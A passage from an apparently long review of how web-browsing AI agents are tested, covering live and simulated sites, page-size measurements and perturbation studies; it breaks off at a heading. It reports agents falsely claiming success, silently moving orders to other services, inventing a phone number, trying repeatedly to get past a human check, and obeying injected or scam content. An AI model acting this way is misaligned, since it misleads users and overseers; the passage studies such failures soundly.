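In one run, GLM-5 had to apply for an apartment on the property site Zillow and encountered a check that it was human. It recognised the check, tried repeatedly to get past it, and then left for another rental site, where it did nothing useful. An agent that had stopped at the check and told the user would also have scored zero, although most users would surely prefer that behaviour. Reporting completed, failed and refused runs separately would be more informative. Other researchers could do this for the existing results using the published recordings.

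### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Website owners can also sue to keep agents out. The leading American case concerns Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI tool that shops on Amazon for its users. A court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

In August, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban, finding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon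 Bid To Block Perplexity*). The lawsuit was still going on in August (Begeek, 2026, *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*).

The ruling makes live testing in the United States look less risky than it did in March. But the court was deciding on a temporary ban, and judged only how likely Amazon was to win one kind of claim, so Rijo's claim that no statute lets retailers bar such traffic seems too strong. A site could still argue that an agent breaks its terms of use, and courts elsewhere may rule differently.

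The court's reasoning also applies less clearly to research runs than to ordinary shopping. Perplexity's tool acts for a customer who wants to buy something, whereas the researchers in *ClawBench* operate the agent and invent the customer, Alex Green, who never intends to pay. It is unclear whether a court would treat this invented customer as a user. A site's operator may object more to invented accounts and abandoned checkouts than to a real customer's agent, especially if hundreds of runs arrive at once. Zhang and colleagues advise other researchers to respect websites' policies and avoid heavy automated traffic. Following this advice limits how often anyone can repeat the test, even though noisy live tests especially need repetition.

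### Harmful actions and hostile pages

Some tests try to make an agent do harm. A researcher might hide an instruction in a product review telling the agent to forward the user's email to a stranger, then count how often the agent obeys. On a public shopping site, other customers' agents could read the same review, and a test agent that obeyed would send real messages from a real account.

Blocking the final request doesn't solve this. For a food order, an annotator can identify the request in advance, because every successful run ends with it. But an agent that follows a hostile instruction could do damage in many ways, and private information can leave the browser in requests that look ordinary. The researchers would have to block everything that might cause harm, and the site would stop working normally.

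Simulated sites remove most of these difficulties. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* (2026) introduces Zoo, a private network of working applications that includes email, online shops, shared workspaces, web analytics and an identity management service. Because the applications are linked, a security test can follow an attack through later steps that a test with a single isolated site would miss. For example, an agent misled by a page in the shop could open the mailbox, find a password-reset message and use it to take over another account.

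Zoo also gives researchers full access to the data behind each application, so they can check whether the agent sent a message or changed an account unrelated to its task, even if the final page shows no trace of this. Because Zoo resets everything to the same state, they can also repeat an attack many times and change one detail at a time. The evaluations built on Zoo so far are proofs of concept.

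An agent can do something it shouldn't even when a page isn't hostile. Yuan and colleagues cite results from ST-WebAgentBench, the version of *WebArena* with added safety rules, where success falls from 24.3% to 15.0% when runs that break a rule no longer count as successes. About 38% of the successful runs therefore broke at least one rule.

It isn't known whether the share would be similar on live websites, where the rules are mostly unwritten. A user who orders from Uber Eats probably assumes that the agent won't open an account with a competitor, but is unlikely to say so. Live sites also contain more offers, warnings and pre-selected options that could mislead an agent. On the other hand, a site that asks for confirmation before each important step might prevent some violations.

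The *ClawBench* recordings include a few such violations. Some agents silently moved an Uber Eats order to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes. Sonnet 4.6 gave the charity Make-A-Wish a made-up phone number, and the judge passed the run. These cases come from a selection of runs the researchers read closely, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Live tests that block the order also can't show what an agent does after a successful one. The agent never sees a confirmation page, so it has no chance to notice that the delivery date is wrong. The recording also ends too early to show whether the agent would have pressed the button again because the page was slow, and bought two dinners. A replica can let the order go through, but only on a checkout page that the researchers built.

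## Measurements of page size and structure

A checkout page built by researchers probably contains less than the real one it imitates. Deng and colleagues report the best-known figures on such differences, with an average of 28 elements per page in MiniWoB++, 38 in WebShop and 1,135 in their own Mind2Web recordings. RUSS, an older set of 80 tasks on 22 real websites, averages 801 elements per page. The WebShop figure presumably refers to the version that people used, since the models received only text and a list of buttons.

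### How large an ordinary page is

HTTP Archive's *Markup* (2024), a survey of HTML use across the public web, found a median of 594 elements on mobile pages. A tenth of the pages had 180 or fewer, and a tenth had 1,716 or more. WebAIM (2025), an organisation that studies web accessibility, examined the home pages of a million popular sites and found a mean of 1,257 elements, rising to 1,465 for the most popular 100,000. *DOM size* (2026), which covers about 180,000 sites, reports a median of 695 elements, with 1% of sites exceeding 6,465.

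The means are about twice the medians because a few very large pages pull them up. The *Mind2Web* figure is a mean, so WebAIM's is the fairer comparison, and it shows that the recorded pages are of ordinary size for popular sites. The average MiniWoB++ page is far below the normal range, with less than a sixth as many elements as a public page at the tenth percentile.

Home pages are still growing. Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026) and Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* both give WebAIM's latest mean as 1,437 elements per home page and describe this as a 22.5% rise in one year. WebAIM's 2025 mean was 1,257, however, which makes the one-year rise 14%. The 22.5% figure matches the growth since 2024.

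HTTP Archive's median instead fell from 653 in 2022 to 594 in 2024. HTTP Archive takes this as a sign that pages are getting leaner, but the whole decrease could come from a change in the sample, which had contained only home pages and in 2024 also included secondary pages such as articles and login screens.

### Different counts of the same recordings

Four papers have measured the *Mind2Web* pages. One of them, *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (Kil, Song and colleagues, 2024), also reports about 500 tokens of HTML per page for MiniWoB++.

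| Measured by | Size of an average page | Tokens of HTML |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 1,135 elements | not given |
| Kil and colleagues | 1,135 elements | about 44,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues, cleaned test sets | 494 to 612 elements | 91,163 to 123,274 |
| Kwon and Lee | 2,473 DOM nodes | not given |

A DOM tree contains nodes that are not elements, such as text and comments. If Kwon and Lee counted every node, that would explain most of the difference between 2,473 and 1,135. The cleaned test sets have about half as many elements as the original recordings, probably because cleaning removed elements that don't affect what the page displays.

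The token counts are harder to reconcile. The cleaned pages have fewer elements than Kil and colleagues report but more than twice as many tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per element instead of 39. The researchers may have kept different amounts of each element's code, which can include a long list of styling instructions even for a single button. They may also have used different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-2's tokenizer for at least some of their counts, and it probably splits HTML into smaller pieces than newer ones do. Token counts from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing environments.

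Zheng and colleagues' example page, which has 423 elements, is also unusual because its HTML takes 129 times as many tokens as its screenshot. Across the three cleaned test sets, screenshots average 4,172 to 4,653 tokens, so the HTML is only 21 to 30 times as long.

### Large pages that are easy to use

Self-hosted sites vary as much as public ones. Kwon and Lee report the number of accessibility tree nodes on one sample page from each of five *WebArena* sites, and how often GPT-5.1 completed the tasks on each site.

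| Site | Sample page | Nodes | Tasks completed on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | A discussion with 129 comments | 4,151 | 65.1% |
| GitLab | A project's front page | 546 | 46.1% |
| Shop | Home page | 343 | 39.0% |
| Shop administration | Dashboard | 217 | 57.1% |
| Map | Driving directions | 176 | 24.8% |

The agent did best on the site with the largest sample page and worst on the site with the smallest. One page per site is too little to establish a pattern, and the tasks differ between sites. The map result may also be too low, because the study sent those tasks to the live OpenStreetMap service, where newer data could make some of the stored answers wrong. Still, size is a weak guide to difficulty. A long discussion repeats the same few elements for every comment, so an agent that understands one comment understands them all. A map page has few elements because most of its information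 is in the image.

The HTML of self-hosted business software can be very long. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) reports that raw pages in WorkArena, which tests agents on the ServiceNow platform, range from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens.

### What the counts leave out

Element counts can miss a large part of a page when it is in a frame. A frame is a page embedded in another page, and sites often use one for a payment form. The frame has its own DOM, so a count of the elements in the outer page may include the whole form as a single element. If the harness reads only the outer page's DOM, the agent can't see the card number field.

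Counting elements in the HTML that the server sends can miss much of what a visitor sees, because scripts add elements after the page arrives. HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025) found that 98.1% of pages request at least one JavaScript file. WebAIM counted elements after the scripts had run, but its count may still miss a calendar that appears only after a click, even though that calendar may be the hardest control in the task.

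Missing labels make a page harder to use without making it larger. WebAIM found that 34.2% of form fields had no proper label in the code and that 29.6% of home pages had at least one button with no text. A label can also be far from its control. In a truck rental task that Kil and colleagues describe, the HTML identifies the pick-up time menu only as "combobox". On the screen, the menu is next to a button that reads "Pick-up Mar22", but the two may not be close together in the HTML. The same task has two identical "Select" buttons, and an agent can tell which truck is cheaper only from the price displayed near each.

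The most common element on the web is the div, a container with no function of its own, which makes up 29% of all elements according to HTTP Archive. A developer can style a div as a button and attach a script that responds to clicks. The developer can also add the attribute role="button", which identifies the element as a button to assistive software. WebAIM found an average of 3.6 such attributes per home page. Without the attribute, the accessibility tree may contain the words "Find Your Truck" with no sign that they are clickable, even though they look like a button on the screen.

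### Mind2Web's two-stage method

Harnesses usually remove much of a page before the model sees it. In 2023, Deng and colleagues had little choice, because whole pages were too long or too expensive for the language models of the time. Their method, called MindAct, works as follows:

1. A small language model scores every element on the page separately. It reads the task, the earlier actions and a short description of the element, which includes its type, text and main attributes and the text of the elements directly above and below it in the tree.
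2. A program keeps the 50 elements with the highest scores and cuts the page down to these and their neighbours.
3. A larger model receives the candidates in groups of five, each with the option "none of these", and picks at most one from each group.
4. The chosen elements form new groups, and the process repeats until one is left or the model has rejected them all. The model also writes the operation and any text to type.

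With 50 candidates, the first round has ten questions. If the model picks an element in four of them, those four elements form one new group, and one more question settles the choice.

The smallest version of Flan-T5 that Deng and colleagues tested did much better with the multiple-choice format. On new tasks from familiar sites, its step success rate was 41.0% when it chose from lists and 17.5% when it had to write out the target element itself. A small classifier working alone picked the right element in 26.8% of steps. Small models are thus much better at discarding irrelevant elements than at making the final choice, though even the top 50 elements lacked the right one in more than a tenth of steps.

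One weakness of the ranking step is that it describes each element by its place in the code. Kil and colleagues gave both stages the text of each element's nearest neighbors on the screen, and also gave the small ranking model information about how the elements look. These changes raised the results by an average of 3.7 percentage points over nine measures.

### Current ways to shorten a page

Most text-based harnesses now start from the accessibility tree and shorten it further. Zhou and colleagues already offered an option to show only the part of the page that fits in the browser window. The text harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) keeps only visible, clickable elements and gives each a short identifier, so the model can't misspell an element's address in the code. The harness limits the input to 26,000 tokens and replaces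 the oldest turns with a short summary when a run would exceed that limit.

Such filtering can also remove useful information. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows the same shop administration page as a rich and a simple tree. In the rich version, the text "Scope:" comes before a button called "All Store Views", and the button is marked as opening a menu. The simple version has the button but neither clue. The sample input in *SCUBA* (2025), a test on the business software Salesforce, includes several entries that contain little more than the word "Expand". The harness also supplies a screenshot with numbered marks, which shows what each entry would expand.

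Other methods choose what to keep based on the task. According to Enomoto and colleagues, in Prune4Web a model writes a short program that scores the elements, so no model has to read the full page. FocusAgent uses a smaller language model to pick the relevant lines of the accessibility tree.

Kwon and Lee shorten the page by region instead of by element. A small trained model divides the tree into parts, such as a search form or a product card, and another writes a one-line description of each part's purpose. The agent's model selects the regions that matter for the task. It receives those in full and only the descriptions of the rest, and it can request the whole page if something is missing. While the agent stays on the same page, the harness adds only what has changed.

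Across four models on *WebArena*, this cut the average input from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens per step and raised the success rate by 2.3 points. The increase for any one model could be due to chance, but all four improved. The method may not work as well on live sites. Kwon and Lee trained it on real pages but kept only the 9% on which a checking model found no badly formed region, and they attribute most of the rejections to noise on real websites. The check was strict, excluding a page for one bad region out of about 25. They also note that the method depends on how well a site describes its elements, which *WebArena*'s sites do consistently.

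### What screenshots add

Yuan and colleagues ran two models on the 934 *WebForge* tasks, first with a screenshot and the DOM, then with the DOM alone. Their table also groups the tasks by how much they depend on reading images.

| Tasks | Gemini 3 Pro, both | Gemini 3 Pro, DOM only | Gemini 3 Flash, both | Gemini 3 Flash, DOM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 51.2% |
| Low visual complexity | 90.8% | 87.4% | 83.1% | 86.0% |
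| Medium visual complexity | 78.9% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 42.6% |
| High visual complexity | 55.8% | 28.9% | 46.8% | 18.9% |

Removing the screenshot lowered both models' scores by about 16 points overall but made little difference on the visually simple tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better without it. Many of the other tasks were designed with necessary facts in images. In the wedding task, for example, the prices and flowering times are in charts. The result shows that an agent needs to see information that is available only as an image, but it is weak evidence that screenshots help an agent navigate a crowded page.

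Leaving out the screenshot didn't always reduce token use. On tasks of medium overall difficulty, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's turns from 13 to 30 and the tokens it read per task from 304,000 to 854,000. Yuan and colleagues did not test screenshots alone, so their figures don't isolate the DOM's contribution.

### When a longer input helps

Enomoto and colleagues come closest to varying size while keeping the task fixed. They ran the same 330 WorkArena tasks with the accessibility tree (about 6,700 tokens per step) and with the HTML (about 56,700). The table gives success rates for some of the models.

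| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |

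The longer HTML input helped the stronger models and hurt most of the weaker ones. It led gpt-oss-20b to name nonexistent elements more often. GPT-5.1 did not do this, and it tried to click elements covered by others less often. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that it used the layout information in their HTML to tell which elements were on top.

The HTML contains more information as well as more text, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. List filtering accounts for 11.8 points of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 14.6-point gain, equivalent to about 39 of the 60 filtering tasks. Such a large gain on one kind of task suggests that the accessibility tree left out information needed for filtering.

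The notation also affected the results, since the tree used indentation and the HTML used tags. GPT-5.1's advantage with HTML fell from 17.5 to 13.3 points when both used tags, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 11.2 to 2.7 points when both used indentation. The benefit for GPT-5.1 therefore seems real, while most of Gemini's may have come from the notation.

GPT-5.1 did better with a longer input in this study and with a shorter one in the study by Kwon and Lee. The two results are compatible if the content of the input matters more than its length. In a smaller trial on 165 *WebArena* tasks, Kwon and Lee's region method raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 48.5% to 53.9%. A version that selected single elements shortened the input almost as much but lowered the success rate from 48.5% to 46.1%. GPT-5.1 thus completed nine more tasks with the first method and four fewer with the second, differences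 small enough that the trial supports this explanation only weakly.

### Does DOM size still matter?

The strongest models can read a page's whole HTML and often benefit from it, so long pages are less of an obstacle for them than in 2023. Page size still matters for cost and for smaller models, which many researchers train because they are cheap to run. At the average page sizes in the WorkArena study, a 15-step task takes about 850,000 input tokens with HTML and 100,000 with the accessibility tree.

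Keeping a record of earlier pages makes the input even longer. When Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the accessibility trees from the past nine steps, the input grew to 39,000 tokens per step. Sending only the changes between steps reduced this to 13,700 tokens per step, and the model completed 58.8% of the tasks either way.

An agent that works only from screenshots doesn't read the DOM, so hidden elements don't affect it. The difficulty of a page depends instead on how crowded the visible part is, how small the controls are and how far the agent has to scroll. A row of six similar icons, for example, is easy to misclick, even though it adds much less code than a closed menu with 200 hidden elements.

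None of these comparisons changes the page. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to add elements to a page while keeping the task, the target and the agent's view of the target the same. The result would also depend on what they added. Adding a thousand fragments of a decorative drawing would mostly test whether the model can handle a long input, while adding twenty more "Select" buttons would test whether it can find the right truck.

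## Experiments that alter the page on purpose

A company can replace the pop-up calendar on its truck rental form with a text field overnight, and an agent that coped with the old form may start to fail. To find out whether the field is the cause, researchers need two copies of the site that differ only in that field. They run the same agent on the same tasks in both copies and calculate

effect = success rate on the original − success rate on the altered copy

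Live sites don't allow this comparison because a company may update its prices, advertisements and bot protection in the same month as its form, and any of these changes could lower the score. Ishmam and Marino add that researchers would have to wait years for a major redesign, and by then the stored answers may be out of date too. On a self-hosted site, researchers can hold everything else constant, provided they keep an unaltered copy for comparison. WebForge has no such copy without its pop-ups and delays.

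Even when pages are identical, results vary by chance because an agent may act differently each time it tries a task. Suppose an agent completes 20 of 150 tasks only on the original page and 10 only on the altered copy. The effect is (20 − 10) / 150, or 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(20 + 10) / 150, or 3.7 points, so it could still be luck. Small effects are credible only if researchers repeat the runs or find the same change in several agents.

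### The same sites in six designs

For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Five imitate periods of the web from about 2000 to today, and the sixth is minimal. The articles, products and tasks are the same in all six. The oldest encyclopedia design puts the search box at the bottom of the page and gives long articles no table of contents. In the current news design, the agent must click an icon before typing a search, and the current shop design shows pop-up advertisements.

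People completed 100 of the 103 test tasks (97.1%) on each of the six designs, so the tasks were equally possible on all of them. The table gives success rates for one small open model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, averaged over three runs. A marked screenshot has a label drawn on each element the agent can use.

| What the model receives | Oldest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Current | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
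| HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Marked screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |

With marked screenshots, the model did eight times as well on the best design as on the worst, a difference far too large to be chance. With text, the gap was only seven or eight points, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to about six points among six designs with this many attempts. The current design's poor results with text do look real, because it was the worst or second worst in nine of ten combinations of model and text format, leaving out a model that completed almost nothing. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the older pages are harder to use by sight but have simpler code.

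They conclude that agents relying on vision are more vulnerable to redesigns. That is true of this model with marked screenshots, but may not be true of vision-based agents in general. Gemma-3 12B had nearly the same average success rate with marked screenshots (11.0% against 11.9%), but its results varied by 7.4 points across designs instead of 18.8, and by only 2.6 points with plain screenshots.

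Training on a single design made agents more sensitive to design changes. Training the text model Qwen-3 4B on the oldest design raised its score there only from 22.0% to 23.0%, and lowered its score on the current design from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training on the five historical designs together raised its score on the sixth, which it had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%.

A redesign changes dozens of features at once, so these results can't show how much of the loss came from any one change, such as the search box or the missing table of contents. The models are also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the best of them completed less than 30% of the tasks without extra training. Leading models might handle redesigns much better.

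### Faults between the browser and the site

*WAREX* alters the traffic and leaves the websites unchanged. All browser requests pass through a proxy, a program that can delay a response, replace it with an error page or insert new elements. *WABER*, a related tool, also uses a proxy. The method works with existing tests, including live ones, without changes to their code. As a baseline, *WAREX* ran the agents through the proxy with no faults added, and they did about as well as they did without the proxy.

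The network fault is a ten-second delay and an error page. The server fault returns code 500, a general server error. In another set of runs, a few sentences in the agent's instructions told it to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table shows success rates, all with GPT-4o.

| Test | No fault | Network fault | Network fault, told to refresh | Server fault | Server fault, told to refresh |
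|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena and REAL, the agents mostly gave up. Their average run on WebArena fell from 12.6 steps to about three. WebVoyager's agent kept trying for longer than usual after a network fault but still failed. It did much better after server faults because its harness restarts from Google when a page doesn't load.

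*WAREX* concludes that success remains significantly lower even when the agent is told to refresh, which holds for WebArena and REAL but not for WebVoyager, where the instruction restored nearly all of the lost success. (The paper's text gives a gain of only 0.25% there for server faults, which doesn't match its table.) Much of the measured loss therefore occurs because agents don't reload failed pages, which a harness could do for them. Training can also teach agents to do this. The 2026 version of *WAREX* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model recovered from errors 88.9% more often, in relative terms, after training on examples of recovery.

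Delaying scripts had less consistent effects. A ten-second delay made no real difference on WebVoyager, whose live pages load many scripts, but it did more harm on the simpler sites of WebArena and REAL. The effect also depended on the software that controls the browser. Delays above five seconds hurt agents that used Playwright, while an agent that used Selenium tolerated delays of up to 30 seconds.

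A final experiment added a pop-up offering free bitcoin to REAL's replicas. Its large "accept" button led to another site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, and the model that clicked least often of the three did so in 97. Some agents then continued their task on the wrong site, including one that searched there for a laptop. The same agents usually closed harmless pop-ups correctly, so their difficulty was judging the offer rather than operating the window.

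### Six disturbances on ten generated sites

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system generate ten sites for *StressWeb*, including a shop, a calendar and a file manager, and then checked the sites by hand. They ran 149 tasks on the undisturbed sites and again under each of six disturbances. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field, so an agent can earn credit for a task it doesn't finish. The table gives averages over eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

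| Disturbance | What changes | Checkpoints passed | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.9% | |
| Noise in the code | Fragmented text, hidden decoy elements | 49.9% | 4.0 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.2% | 7.7 |
| Visual distortion | Elements rotated, moved or resized | 45.8% | 8.1 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 10.9 |
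| Double click, announced | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 22.6 |
| Double click, unannounced | The same, without the explanation | 26.2% | 27.7 |

Every model did worse under every disturbance, so even the four-point drop is probably real. According to Bai and colleagues, agents cope best with changes to what they see, less well with unreliable actions, and worst with changed rules. Changed rules clearly hurt agents most, but the rest of this order is unclear because visual distortion lowered scores slightly more than failed actions did.

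Human testers passed every checkpoint in every setting. They needed 7.0 steps on the undisturbed sites and 10.3 when actions failed at random. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take about 7 / 0.65 = 10.8 steps, so they probably did that. When a single click only selected a button, they soon tried a double click and finished in 7.7 steps. The agents often kept clicking, and in 96% of their runs with this unannounced rule they repeated the same action immediately at least once. In one run they did so 92 times.

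The agents also did poorly on the undisturbed sites. They averaged 62 steps there, about nine times as many as people, with a limit of 100. A disturbance that adds a few steps can push a run over that limit. The older o4-mini also beat GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the harness limited some of the stronger models. In a better harness, the same disturbances might hurt performance less.

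Newer models are still affected. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, most of them with GPT-5.5 and one with Claude Opus 4.8, against 42 kinds of interface noise. It counted a task as solved if the agent completed it at least once in three attempts. By this measure, noise reduced success by 13.8% to 78.6% in relative terms, depending on the agent. Two of the seven were phone agents. Every run was limited to ten steps, which left few steps to recover from an interruption.

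### One control, built several ways

*WebPageBench* comes closest to the experiment with the truck form. Emelyanov and colleagues built six sites where a setting swaps one control without changing the instruction or the conditions for success. On the hotel site, depending on the setting, the agent enters the number of guests through a pop-up, plus and minus buttons, a menu or a row of buttons. All four versions log the same event, with the number of rooms and guests, so the same check works for each.

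The test has 65 original tasks and 87 variants. In 82 of the variants only one setting differs, and in 12 of those it is only a dark colour theme. Even a single control changes several things at once, such as the page's code, the number of actions and the position of buttons. A drop in success would therefore show that the agent is sensitive to the control, but not which of these changes caused the drop.

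*WebPageBench* has the cleanest design of the four studies, but its published results for September 2026 don't yet show whether scores drop from the original tasks to their variants, because they give one score for all 152 tasks. They do show how far an agent's own report agrees with what it did.

### Claims of success and the event log

Each *WebPageBench* task lists the events that must occur, 3.4 on average. To buy a train ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg, the agent has to choose the two cities, a date, a train and the economy tariff, add the ticket to the basket and pay. An agent that meets six of these seven conditions but picks the wrong tariff fails. The program doesn't read the agent's final message, and it separately records the harness's signal that the task is done. The agent may therefore claim a success that the log doesn't confirm, or complete a task without saying so.

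The table gives both kinds of error for some of the 24 combinations of model and harness, as shares of all 152 tasks.

| Model and harness | Claimed | Confirmed by the log | False claims | Unreported successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 0.7% | 11.8% |
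| OpenCUA-72B, own harness | 72.4% | 42.1% | 30.3% | 0% |
| Fara-1.5-9B, own harness | 57.2% | 63.8% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The first two rows use the same model and have similar true success rates, but false claims fall from 62 to five. With OpenManus, three models declared every task finished, so the declaration is almost useless for judging whether the agent succeeded. A small difference between the totals can also hide many errors. Fara's claimed and true success rates are less than seven points apart, yet its report was wrong on 34 tasks, because 12 false claims partly offset 22 unreported successes.

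Agents seem more likely to falsely claim success on difficult pages. Bai and colleagues found that agents already claimed more successes than they achieved on undisturbed sites. When buttons needed a double click, real successes fell much faster than claimed ones, and agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. This is worse for a user than an ordinary failure, because nothing indicates that the task, such as booking a truck, was never completed.

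### How far the effects can be ranked

Only the disturbances in *StressWeb* can be ranked directly, because they were tested with the same sites, tasks, models and scoring. Even there, the order depends on how strong each disturbance is. Failed actions lowered scores by 7.7 points at a failure rate of 35%, and at 70% they might well lower scores more than the pop-ups did.

At most, one can compare relative losses across studies. In *WAREX*, the network fault removed 70% to 95% of an agent's successes and the server fault 28% to 58%. The disturbances in *StressWeb* removed 7% to 51% of the checkpoints passed. In *TIMEWARP*, Qwen-3 VL 8B did 27% worse on its worst design than on its best when it read HTML, and 88% worse with marked screenshots. These figures don't form a single ranking because they mix completed tasks with partial credit, and models of very different ability. *TIMEWARP* also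 compares the best design with the worst, which makes the loss look larger than a comparison with a fixed original would.

In both *WAREX* and *StressWeb*, agents' performance fell most when the usual action stopped working and they had to try something else, such as reloading the page or clicking twice. Untidy code and distorted layouts did less harm. This pattern may not hold for every model, since in *TIMEWARP* a change of design was enough to eliminate most of a small model's successes when it used marked screenshots.

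### Do real sites fail in these ways?

The main objection to all four studies is that the researchers chose the changes. Real sites may produce other faults, or the same ones in different proportions, and the proportions matter a great deal. If each task meets at most one fault, the expected loss on real sites is

expected loss = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …

where *q* is the share of tasks in which a fault occurs and *d* is the drop it causes. Suppose pop-ups interrupt 30% of tasks and an unannounced double click is necessary in 0.1%. With the drops from *StressWeb*, pop-ups would cost 0.3 × 10.9 = 3.3 points and double clicks 0.03. The two shares are invented, but few websites other than file managers require a double click, so the disturbance with the largest effect in the experiment may well be the least important in practice.

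The studies answer this objection in different ways. *WAREX* took its faults from research on web failures published between 2005 and 2011, which supports the choice of faults but is weak evidence of how common they are now. Bai and colleagues call their disturbances controlled abstractions and acknowledge that real sites can combine several at once. They also argue that the tasks themselves did not become harder, since people still completed them. This is a good reason to think the disturbances are fair, but it doesn't show that they are common.

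Ishmam and Marino present the best evidence that their sites are realistic. They measured 246 pages and found that the designs follow the documented history of the web. For example, table-based layouts give way to modern ones, and support for small screens appears at about the right time. They claim only that the designs vary in historically plausible ways, not that they match the real pages of particular years. Emelyanov and colleagues use ordinary booking-site controls, but state that their test does not measure performance on production websites.

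There is little direct evidence of how often agents meet such faults, and neither *WAREX* nor *StressWeb* reports rates. The *Mind2Web* recordings can't provide them either, because Deng and colleagues removed pop-ups from them. None of the four studies tests sites that block automated visitors, the most common cause of failure in the *ClawBench* sample.

Two tests from neighbouring fields suggest how to do better. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents that keep online services running, bases its schedule of faults on the categories in a study of incidents. Web researchers could collect similar data by logging every pop-up, error page and failed click during live runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, deliberately sets its fault rate above realistic levels but also varies it. Readers can use the resulting curve to estimate how much performance drops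 at whatever rate turns out to be realistic. *StressWeb*'s adjustable settings would allow the same, but its published results cover only one level of each disturbance.

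## Comparisons of the same agents across environments

A developer who has tested two agents on self-hosted sites will usually want to know how they would do on the live web. The self-hosted results could help in three ways. An agent's scores may be similar in both environments, so that one that completes 60% of tasks in one completes about 60% in the other. The two agents may rank in the same order in both. Training in one environment may also raise an agent's score in the other.

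Agents can keep the same ranking across environments even when their scores change. For example, one agent might score 70% on replicas and 40% on live sites, while another scores 50% and 20%. The replica scores would be enough to choose between these two agents, but not to decide whether either can do a task such as renting a truck without supervision.

### What each comparison held constant

A difference between two scores reflects the environment only if little else changed. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison in *Deep Research Bench*. They tested research agents, which answer questions by searching and reading, and gave the same agents the same tasks on the live web and on stored pages. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran seven agents on three live tests. The table lists both with the main comparisons from earlier studies.

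| Comparison | Agent | Tasks | Sites | Page format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: WebShop, then Amazon and eBay | Same | Same | Different | Same, after conversion | Same formula, applied by a program or by people |
| Zheng and colleagues: recorded and live pages | Same | Nearly the same | Same, at different dates | Same | Different |
| Srivastava and colleagues: *WARC-Bench* and *WebArena* | Same | Different | Different | Same | Different checks |
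| Agent-E on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web | Perhaps different versions | Different | Different, all live | Probably the same | People, with different standards |
| Kapoor and colleagues: AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web | Same | Different | Different, all live | Same | Different |
| Kapoor and colleagues: two harnesses on Online-Mind2Web | Same models, different harnesses | Same | Same | Different | Presumably the same |
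| Awadallah and colleagues: three live tests | Same | Different | Different, all live | Same | Different judges |
| Bosse and colleagues: stored and live pages | Same | Same | Same, as far as the store covers them | Same | Same |
| Im and colleagues: recorded phone screens and working apps | Same | Same | Same apps | Same | Different |

Only Bosse and colleagues kept nearly everything except the environment the same. In the WebShop test and the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, a program scored the agents in one environment and people scored them in the other. The table omits ClawBench because its models ran in a different harness from the ones used to get their higher scores elsewhere.

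### Stored pages and live search

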